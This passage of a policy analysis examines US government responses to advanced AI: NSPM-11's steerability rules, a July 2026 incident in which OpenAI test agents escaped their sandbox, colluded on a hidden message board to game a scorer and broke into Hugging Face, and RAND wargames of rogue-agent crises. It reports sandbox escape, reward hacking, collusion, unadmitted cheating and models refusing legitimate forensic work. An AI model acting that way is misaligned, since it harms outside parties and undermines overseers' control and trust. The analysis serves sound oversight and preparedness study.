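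The memorandum cites foreign competitors as a reason for agencies to adopt AI faster. It says these competitors kept developing military AI while earlier administrations tied up American agencies in bureaucracy, and it calls for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. This is an official argument for racing, although it does not concern how fast companies develop AI.

### Steerable by whom

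NSPM-11 calls for much of what "alignment" means, though it doesn't use the word. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives", and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An agency that took these definitions seriously would have to fund alignment research, since nobody can yet guarantee either property in a frontier model. As written, the memorandum is therefore better for alignment than the NSA's testing program, which covers only hacking.

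But the research has no deadline or budget of its own, while buying models faster has a 120-day deadline, so officials who have to do both will probably do the buying first. The memorandum's definition of an AI incident is also too narrow. It covers "performance degradation", data loss and leaks, including those caused by malfunctions and attacks. An AI agent that competently pursued the wrong goal might not count, because its performance wouldn't have degraded.

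Steerability also doesn't settle whose objectives the system should pursue. In this dispute, the developer and the user wanted different things. A perfectly steerable model would carry out mass surveillance if its operator asked. Better alignment techniques would weaken Amodei's argument about reliability, but not the argument about what the government should be allowed to do.

The rule against disabling models could be a serious safety problem. Suppose a company finds, months after the Pentagon installed its model, that the model lies to its operators in certain situations. The company could withdraw the model from an ordinary customer that day. Under NSPM-11, it would have to convince officials first, possibly during a war, when they would be most reluctant to lose the model. The memorandum sets no deadline for their answer. Meanwhile, the company couldn't look for the problem in the Pentagon's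 records, because it can't see what classified users ask the model or what risk scores the monitoring software gives those requests. The Pentagon could see the records but might not know what to look for.

There are good arguments for the rule. A foreign spy, or a misaligned agent inside the company, could use a remote off switch to disable American forces, and the company itself might use it to win a contract dispute. The government can still shut the model down itself, as controllability requires. A reasonable compromise would be to require companies to report dangerous faults immediately and a named official to decide within hours whether to suspend the model.

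NSPM-11 puts availability ahead of control, much as the armed services did when they resisted locks on nuclear weapons. It enforces availability by threatening to cancel contracts, but leaves the techniques for keeping AI under control to future research.

### Planning for superhuman AI

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office had earlier signed the $200 million agreement with Anthropic. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission did not change. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). An official with "super intelligence" in their title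 may therefore work on buying ordinary AI products such as chatbots.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must develop policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It must also consider what rivals are developing, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. It is unclear whether the committee has started work. If it has, it may be the only group in the Pentagon with a legal duty to consider a scenario with millions of superhuman agents.

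Without a plan from that committee, the Pentagon would probably do what it did in February and demand access for all lawful uses, this time to the agents. But Hegseth could blacklist Anthropic because he had other suppliers. If only one company had superhuman agents, excluding it would mean going without them, so the Pentagon would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. If the company had good evidence that its agents weren't safe to deploy, it would have to persuade officials who were already preparing to force it to hand them over.

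## The July 2026 agent break-in and the federal task force

The nearest real event to the country of geniuses happened in July 2026, during a routine OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. The test ran in a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. They were looking for something that might help them pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI calls the break-in the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

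METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records afterward. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed interested in deceiving people.

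Amodei's country of geniuses would have about 40,000 times as many agents as the July break-in. But the break-in is the only time so far that the US government has had to react to a large group of AI agents doing something together that nobody wanted.

### Who found out, and when

Private companies did nearly all the detecting. The dates up to 21 July come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

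| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
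| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public and says it has reported the attack to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
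| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 31 July | The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 3 August | Five senators write to the administration |
| 4 August | White House staff meet AI companies |
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats send OpenAI 23 questions |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 4 October | Trump announces a task force |
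| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI had its first warning eight weeks before it understood what had happened. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In early July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realize that the agents were using a message board, although other employees had seen it in May and June. The delay was damaging because the agents worked fast. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks.

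The FBI seems to have been the first federal agency to hear about the attack. Hugging Face had already called it by the time OpenAI got in touch about its agents, according to a source in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters couldn't establish whether it had opened an investigation. (OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't say what they were.)

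It is much less clear what the rest of the government knew. Neither company's account of its initial response mentions CISA, the NSA or the White House, though someone may have told them. In a letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026), members of Congress were still asking OpenAI on 10 August whether it had informed any government agency. CISA, which defends civilian networks, would have been a natural agency to call. But in May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had reported that CISA never replaced its departed chief AI officer, and that companies had trouble working out whom to share threat information with.

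Attribution took about a week, compared with about seven years for the anthrax letters, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used or who was running them. It found out because OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and asked about them. For at least four days, the FBI probably had a report of a very skilled attack by an unknown attacker. If this had happened during a crisis with China, officials might well have blamed Beijing.

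A company won't always come forward so quickly. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted a German wiki in another incident, which the company confirmed only after Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

### A mild federal response

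In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, but no federal agency publicly ordered OpenAI to do anything after agents broke into a company in July. OpenAI acted on its own, and by 23 July it reported having shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, though on 29 July it found one more version still running. It stopped training the main model on 25 July.

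Officials may have seen no need for an order, because the break-in at Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI identified its agents. Still, the contrast suggests that officials find it easier to restrict who may use a model than to deal with agents that misbehave inside a company.

The White House met AI companies on 4 August, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The next day, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described work on "secret safety measures". These appear to be the testing framework that Trump ordered in June, before the break-in, rather than a response to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) expected the framework to set rules for the government's early access to models, including on confidentiality,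 insider risk and intellectual property.

The framework probably wouldn't have prevented the July incident, because its early access applies only to models a company plans to release. OpenAI (2026) says the main model was an internal prototype it never intended to release. The agents also escaped during OpenAI's own testing, which the framework doesn't supervise.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. A Semafor columnist was less worried because he thought there wasn't yet much to hide. If he is right, the government had little it could use against the next incident.

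Five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Most of the letter is about the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it cites the break-in as an example of the risks. The senators feared that customers who couldn't count on American models would switch to Chinese ones, as Hugging Face had done during its investigation. American models refused to analyze the attackers' commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the letter, said the administration's approach "risks America's economic security and competitiveness", according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

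The charge seems fair. The senators had to address their letter to six officials, and they asked, among other things, which agencies and officials were responsible for these decisions. Between June and October the administration used an export order, a secret voluntary framework, an accord with companies and a task force. Some improvisation is unavoidable with a new technology, but a company in OpenAI's position would still have struggled to work out which officials to contact.

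House members asked more about control. In a bipartisan letter released by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez said they were concerned that OpenAI had failed to notice its agents' activity in real time. The 29 House Democrats asked whether any model had tried to undermine OpenAI's ability to control future models, a question about alignment. The same day, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) also published a request asking the Speaker to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies.

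California went further and sued OpenAI in November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over records that no outsider has seen.

Britain's AI Security Institute was more open than its American counterpart. In the same week as OpenAI's disclosure, the institute announced that a model it was studying had tried to hack its testing systems, though it didn't name the model's developer, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. In early August it disclosed two more unauthorized actions by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The American center would have found it harder to disclose such incidents because officials had told it in June to stop publishing its test reports.

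Some security analysts treated the break-in as a lesson about China. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the break-in and a speech by Xi Jinping the two "harbingers" of a new age of cyber strategy. On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, CSIS ran an exercise with House members in which an AI agent played Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS must have planned the exercise before the news broke, but its recommendations came afterward. They cover exercises, information sharing and protecting the software that military logistics depend on, and none would require an American laboratory to watch its own agents.

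### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. Other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who had represented the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

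The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which gives it until about 1 February 2027. It is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). In his announcement, Trump said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World". The week before, he had hosted AI executives and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the companies would largely police themselves. It isn't clear how much the July break-in influenced any of this.

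An intelligence chief has some advantages in this job. Clayton can see what the CIA and the NSA know about foreign AI programs, and his office was created to coordinate agencies that tend to work separately. Unlike the Commerce Department, it isn't responsible for promoting industry.

But his office is poorly suited to an accident like the one in July. The agents belonged to an American company, and the law limits what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans. The director of national intelligence can't fine a laboratory or order an inspection, so the task force would have to rely on members who have powers over companies, such as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Clayton's office had also recently lost nearly half its staff.

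Putting Clayton in charge of policy could also distort intelligence. The director of national intelligence is supposed to tell the president the truth, even when it is inconvenient. Suppose Clayton recommends light regulation in February, and analysts at one of his agencies later conclude that American companies are losing control of their agents. Their finding would embarrass him. During the missile gap, the Air Force's interests seem to have influenced its estimates. Clayton's agencies have an interest in this technology too, because Trump's June memorandum ordered them to adopt the best models without delay.

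Intelligence officials also classify things by habit, which could keep findings about misaligned agents from the researchers who need them. The early signs are more encouraging. In mid-October, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that reviews of Clayton in Washington were mostly positive. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies largely by making them disclose their risks, so he may be more comfortable with disclosure than most intelligence chiefs. Securitization theory doesn't predict that an intelligence chief would take over an issue and then rely on ordinary law.

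### Talks with China

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit with China that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke gives both sides' accounts of that meeting in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and Voice of America reported an additional claim by Bessent.

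| Commitment | Basis |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and an incident channel | American announcement after the September summit |
| Some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks about the November talks, without details |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the November talks |
| Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks; absent from the written statements released after the talks |

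Bessent's version would matter most to military planners, but either government could deny having agreed to it. China's phrase is so broad that almost any policy would satisfy it. The incident channel is the only item officials could use in a crisis.

The July break-in shows why Washington and Beijing might need the channel, and why it might not be enough. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company, investigators in Beijing could have traced them to an American company's servers and suspected an American cyber operation. Washington could have used the channel to explain, but OpenAI didn't know until 20 July that its agents were responsible, so before then officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing. The channel will therefore work only if companies notice such incidents quickly and tell the government. Beijing might also not believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered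 an attack would probably call it an accident too.

The talks are modest evidence that the two governments can cooperate on loss of control while they compete. The talks haven't slowed the competition, and the American rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips took effect the same month as the Shenzhen meeting.

### An investigation by invitation

For alignment, the most useful response was an outside investigation that OpenAI arranged. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including written reasoning. They said that, apart from the exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

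But OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. It asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. That excluded the warnings of May and June, the decision to let the test continue, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped the agents, although it has independent evidence about why they acted as they did.

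OpenAI gives three main causes, which it calls a rare combination: some of the test's tasks were impossible, the agents kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents misled them. But the underlying behavior isn't rare. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during testing, according to Nolan (2026). The British institute found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat, and that the models rarely admitted it afterward.

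OpenAI says the system it now uses to read its agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Safeguards already in its commercial products would also have recognized the activity as unsafe, but the company wasn't using them in this test. It has promised to extend its monitoring, penalize misaligned behavior during training, and check the alignment of models it uses only internally.

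If OpenAI keeps those promises, the incident will have helped alignment there. There is no sign that the security work crowded out alignment research. The company also said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", so the incident slowed at least one competitor for a while. But the House Democrats noted press reports that OpenAI was about to show the White House its most powerful model.

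The finding on motive should also interest security agencies, because they are used to opponents they can deter. A government may hold back if it fears sanctions or retaliation, but those threats do little to deter an agent that is only trying to get a better score.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated for root causes, ideally by independent researchers. Similarly, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline crashes whether or not the airline invites it. No federal agency has a comparable duty for AI agents, so the next company to have an incident could refuse an outside investigation. CAISI would be a reasonable choice for the job if Congress gave it the money and the power to demand records.

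Even a well-funded agency would struggle to investigate 50 million agents. Three people spent six days on site studying about 1,300 records. At that rate, studying one record from each agent would take them more than 600 years. Investigators would have to hand most of the reading to other AI agents, and would first need a way to know that those agents were reporting honestly.

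## Simulated National Security Council meetings on an AI crisis

If AI agents caused a national emergency, the president would probably turn for advice to the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council. Records of these meetings usually stay secret for decades. But since 2025, RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has advised the US government on security since the 1940s, has run simulations of them in which the crisis involves advanced AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

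### How RAND's exercises work

An exercise takes two hours and needs ten to sixteen players, who don't have to prepare. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and leads the discussion, while the others play the committee's members. They are supposed to represent the interests of their office, but they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

The exercise has two turns. First an expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what the United States should try to achieve and which of their staffs' options to recommend. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they start again. At the end the facilitator asks what they now think of their earlier decisions. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

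A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts compare notes from several groups that faced the same scenario. They look for the issues that decided players' recommendations, and for abilities and plans players wished they had. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They expect the government to make most AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance, but they think it can still prepare for those crises.

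The format long predates the current concern about AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how senior officials and telecommunications executives used it to work through an information-warfare crisis, and RAND had earlier used it to study nuclear proliferation. In the first year of the AGI series, according to RAND's Rich Girven, the team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

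### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency is the scenario closest to a sudden large population of superhuman AI agents. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and the computers that control water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. The government is considering shutting down digital systems and taking military action against the states it suspects.

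In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. (It also took about a week to attribute the real break-in of July 2026.) The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND's count of who played matters for judging the results.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
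|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the fourth run. The former officials included deputy secretaries, and the current ones included political appointees, civil servants and military officers.

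The main finding is that the players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond assertively and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. Against rogue AI agents, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents could spread. These responses are incompatible because a president can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its help.

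The players also said they would favor more aggressive and preventive action, even if disruptive, if they weren't sure whether more attacks were coming. This makes the problem worse, because officials would feel the most pressure to act when they knew least about whom to act against. If they wrongly blamed China, they could lose the partner they most needed.

Some players looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These are sensible precautions, but most are ordinary cyber defense, and none would make an AI agent less likely to turn on its operators.

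The players also asked for many things that the government didn't have.

| What players wanted | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A way to shut down selected robots, vehicles and other connected machines | Private companies make and run them, some of them abroad, and a compromised machine might need a physical switch |
| Fast analysis of an AI model, including who owns it and whether the attack was an accident | Most of the experts work for AI companies |
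| Ways to deter other countries from taking advantage | The government would already be busy with the cyberattack |
| Weapons against the agents | Ideas ranged from isolating one data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons |
| Communications the agents couldn't compromise | The agents might already control much of the telephone and data network |
| Backups for finance, food and health care | The existing systems might be beyond recovery |
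| A back channel to China about rogue AI | The two sides would need to set it up before the crisis |

Washington and Beijing have since announced an incident channel, but there is little public evidence of the rest. Players in two of the runs also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others pointed out that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

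The request for fast analysis comes closest to alignment research. Once the players knew that agents were responsible, they wanted to understand the agents' motives and "psychology", partly to communicate with them. Alignment researchers don't yet have reliable methods for this. A government that became interested in the subject only a week into the crisis would probably be too late.

In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it during an attack. This would mean relying on new agents just after others had escaped control. If officials didn't know what had gone wrong with the attacking agents, they couldn't be confident that the defending ones didn't have the same fault.

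### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND scenario about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

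Players had to judge technical claims they had no good way to check. They often recommended more investment in AI and looser energy regulation to remove bottlenecks, and they discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also debated what would happen if China reached AGI first. A player who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Careful safety testing would be hard to fit into such a response.

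The players' recommendations varied with what they feared most. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's program or speed up the American one. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This supports the earlier point about securitization that it matters a great deal which threat officials prioritize.

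That result alone isn't surprising, since people usually recommend action against whatever they fear most. The more useful finding is that much of the disagreement depended on whether being first to AGI brings a lasting advantage, a factual question that analysts could study before a crisis. If they wait until a company asks for help, the government will depend on the company's account of what it has built, much as it depended on the Air Force's view of Soviet missiles during the missile gap.

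The order of events may also have influenced the players. They heard about the Chinese program first, so they were already thinking about a race when the American company made its claim. A group that heard about the company first, along with evidence that its system sometimes deceived its operators, might have spent more of the two hours on safety.

### A pandemic, an economic crisis and a national champion

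The series also includes Cyber Surprise, about a sudden shock in cyberspace, and a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the virus scenario with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether AI was a "game changer" for biological weapons or just made existing threats worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also saw a conflict between security and scientific progress, as American microbiologists had after the anthrax letters.

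Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is probably good advice, since it would help in any pandemic. But health officials would have asked for it even without AI in the scenario, as Allison's Model II would predict.

RAND has also tested the economic side of the scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. RAND's scenarios mostly separate mass unemployment from rogue agents, but a real Principals Committee might have to deal with both in the same month.

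The European exercises provide some of the better evidence, because the players were all senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. RAND's European branch developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute.

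In the European scenario, criminals use a frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has funded FlowGPT's developer and publicly backed it as a national champion. If the players acted against the company, they would be admitting their own failure and damaging a strategic asset. They also have no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks, so they have to rely on what the developer chooses to tell them.

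In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer but has none over people who have already downloaded the new model. The NSA's testing program doesn't cover open-weight models either.

The officials spent time arguing about whether they were in a national crisis. Afterward, they wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also wanted independent experts who could evaluate models, and regular information from developers, which governments could require in return for funding or contracts. These measures would help with both alignment and misuse, provided the experts looked for hidden aims and not only hacking ability. The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential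 adversaries.

### When the rival gets to play

RAND's players all represent the United States, and China appears only in their briefings. They can recommend mobilizing against China or making a deal with it, but they never find out how it responds. This is a serious limitation for studying racing, which depends on how each side reacts to the other.

In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States began developing in 2018, four rival teams represent the United States, China and two large technology companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Each turn covers about two years. A team can take two political actions per turn, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and chooses which AI research to fund. It can keep its choices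 secret. The game usually builds toward AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll, influenced by earlier safety work, helps determine whether that AI is safe.

Some patterns recurred:

- In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team that was about to deploy its most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team ever took it.
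- Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves, especially near the end.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.
- In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, one or more of them often cheated.
- Governments mostly reacted to problems caused by the previous generation of AI. Some acted firmly on safety early in the game and then turned to other things.
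- Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events.

These results suggest that racing would be more dangerous than RAND's players assumed when they proposed speeding up American development. Teams that paused before reaching the most advanced AI often got better outcomes, but waiting seems to have become much harder once a team was close to it.

The rules probably produced some of this behavior. Governments could win by gaining military, diplomatic or cyber power, which rewards racing. The designers also assumed that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated them or looked ahead, so governments falling behind was largely built into the game. A team on its last turn has little reason to wait, because the game ends before waiting can bring any benefit. A real company would still have to face customers, courts and possibly the consequences of an accident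 the following year.

The players weren't typical decision-makers either. Nineteen of the 43 games were for university courses, other training courses or student groups, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Most of the people who played Chinese leaders were from Europe or the United States, so their portrayal of China as at least as careful about AI safety as the American government is weak evidence about Beijing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that three of them designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the games.

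### How far to trust the games

RAND's evidence has some of the same weaknesses. Analysts made up two-thirds of the Robot Insurgency players, and many of them study AI risk. They can say what a defense secretary ought to consider, but they haven't spent years defending the Pentagon's budget. According to Allison's Model III, officials' statements in such a meeting depend heavily on their departments' interests. A two-hour conversation among analysts will therefore tend to look more rational and cooperative than a real meeting.

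The scenarios also hinted at some of the answers players gave. Robot Insurgency asked players whom to blame, and attribution became the main finding. It mentioned shutting down digital systems, and every group discussed how to do that. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasize loss of control. Their notetakers recorded both the abilities players requested and those the discussion implied would be useful, so some of the wish list reflects the analysts' interpretation.

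Players don't face real consequences for their decisions. They can ask for backup systems for the whole economy without saying what they would cut to pay for them. The exercises are therefore almost useless for studying crowding out, because nobody has to choose between a team that guards model weights and one that studies alignment. Players also can't lose an election or start a real war, so they may be bolder or more willing to compromise than officials would be.

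The funders of the Robot Insurgency work include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have paid for much work on the dangers of advanced AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no evidence that these donors dictated any conclusions. But donors do influence which questions get studied. A series funded by a chip manufacturer might have included more scenarios in which the government overreacts to a false alarm.

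In testimony to Congress about a war game on Taiwan, the think tank CNAS said that such exercises are "indicative" and not predictive, and that researchers should treat the results of a single run as preliminary. Girven similarly says that RAND's goal is preparedness. So the share of players who wanted to mobilize against China should not be treated as a probability.

The games are much better at finding gaps. If experienced officials can't say how the government would switch off a fleet of compromised robots, then either it has no plan or the plan is so obscure that it might not help. This finding doesn't depend on how realistic the players' motives were. The conflict between mobilizing against China and cooperating with it also holds up well, because it follows from the policies themselves. The real break-in of July 2026 has since given this second finding more weight.

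Games could also provide something closer to experimental evidence. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly. If those groups were less aggressive than the original ones, that would be a reason to fund attribution. Researchers could also test questions about alignment by giving half the groups a reliable report on the agents' aims and seeing whether they still chose to race. They would need many more runs with real officials, and they would have to assign the groups at random.

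### What governments have rehearsed

Allison argued that leaders in a crisis choose from options their organizations have already rehearsed. If he was right, exercises may affect a government's response as well as help forecast it, so it matters which crises officials practice.

Two US exercises on AI and cyberattacks involved human adversaries. In June 2024 the cyber defense agency CISA held the US government's first AI incident exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, with companies including OpenAI and Nvidia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants discussed cyberattacks on AI systems and hackers' use of AI. In the CSIS exercise of July 2026, House members practiced responding to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*,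 2026).

Canada took a broader approach in spring 2025, when the think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start preparing immediately for the most challenging scenarios. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) brought together two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND and elsewhere. According to FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), they looked for "no regrets" steps that would help against both loss of control and misuse.

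AI companies are also rehearsing, though not necessarily for the same problem. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) describes OpenAI's preparations for the political reaction to a catastrophe.

In publicly known exercises, American officials have practiced responding to China more than to AI agents that nobody controls. In the first days of an unexplained attack, they would probably find a plan for confronting China sooner than one for working with it.

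## Proposals for a government superintelligence project, and models of racing

If American officials believed that a rival was about to have millions of superhuman agents, their most far-reaching response would be a government project to build such agents first. The usual goal of such proposals is superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States has no publicly known project of this kind, but people have proposed one, predicted one and planned how to make one safer. Researchers have also built mathematical models of the race it would join.

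### A new Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote both in *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues against such a race.

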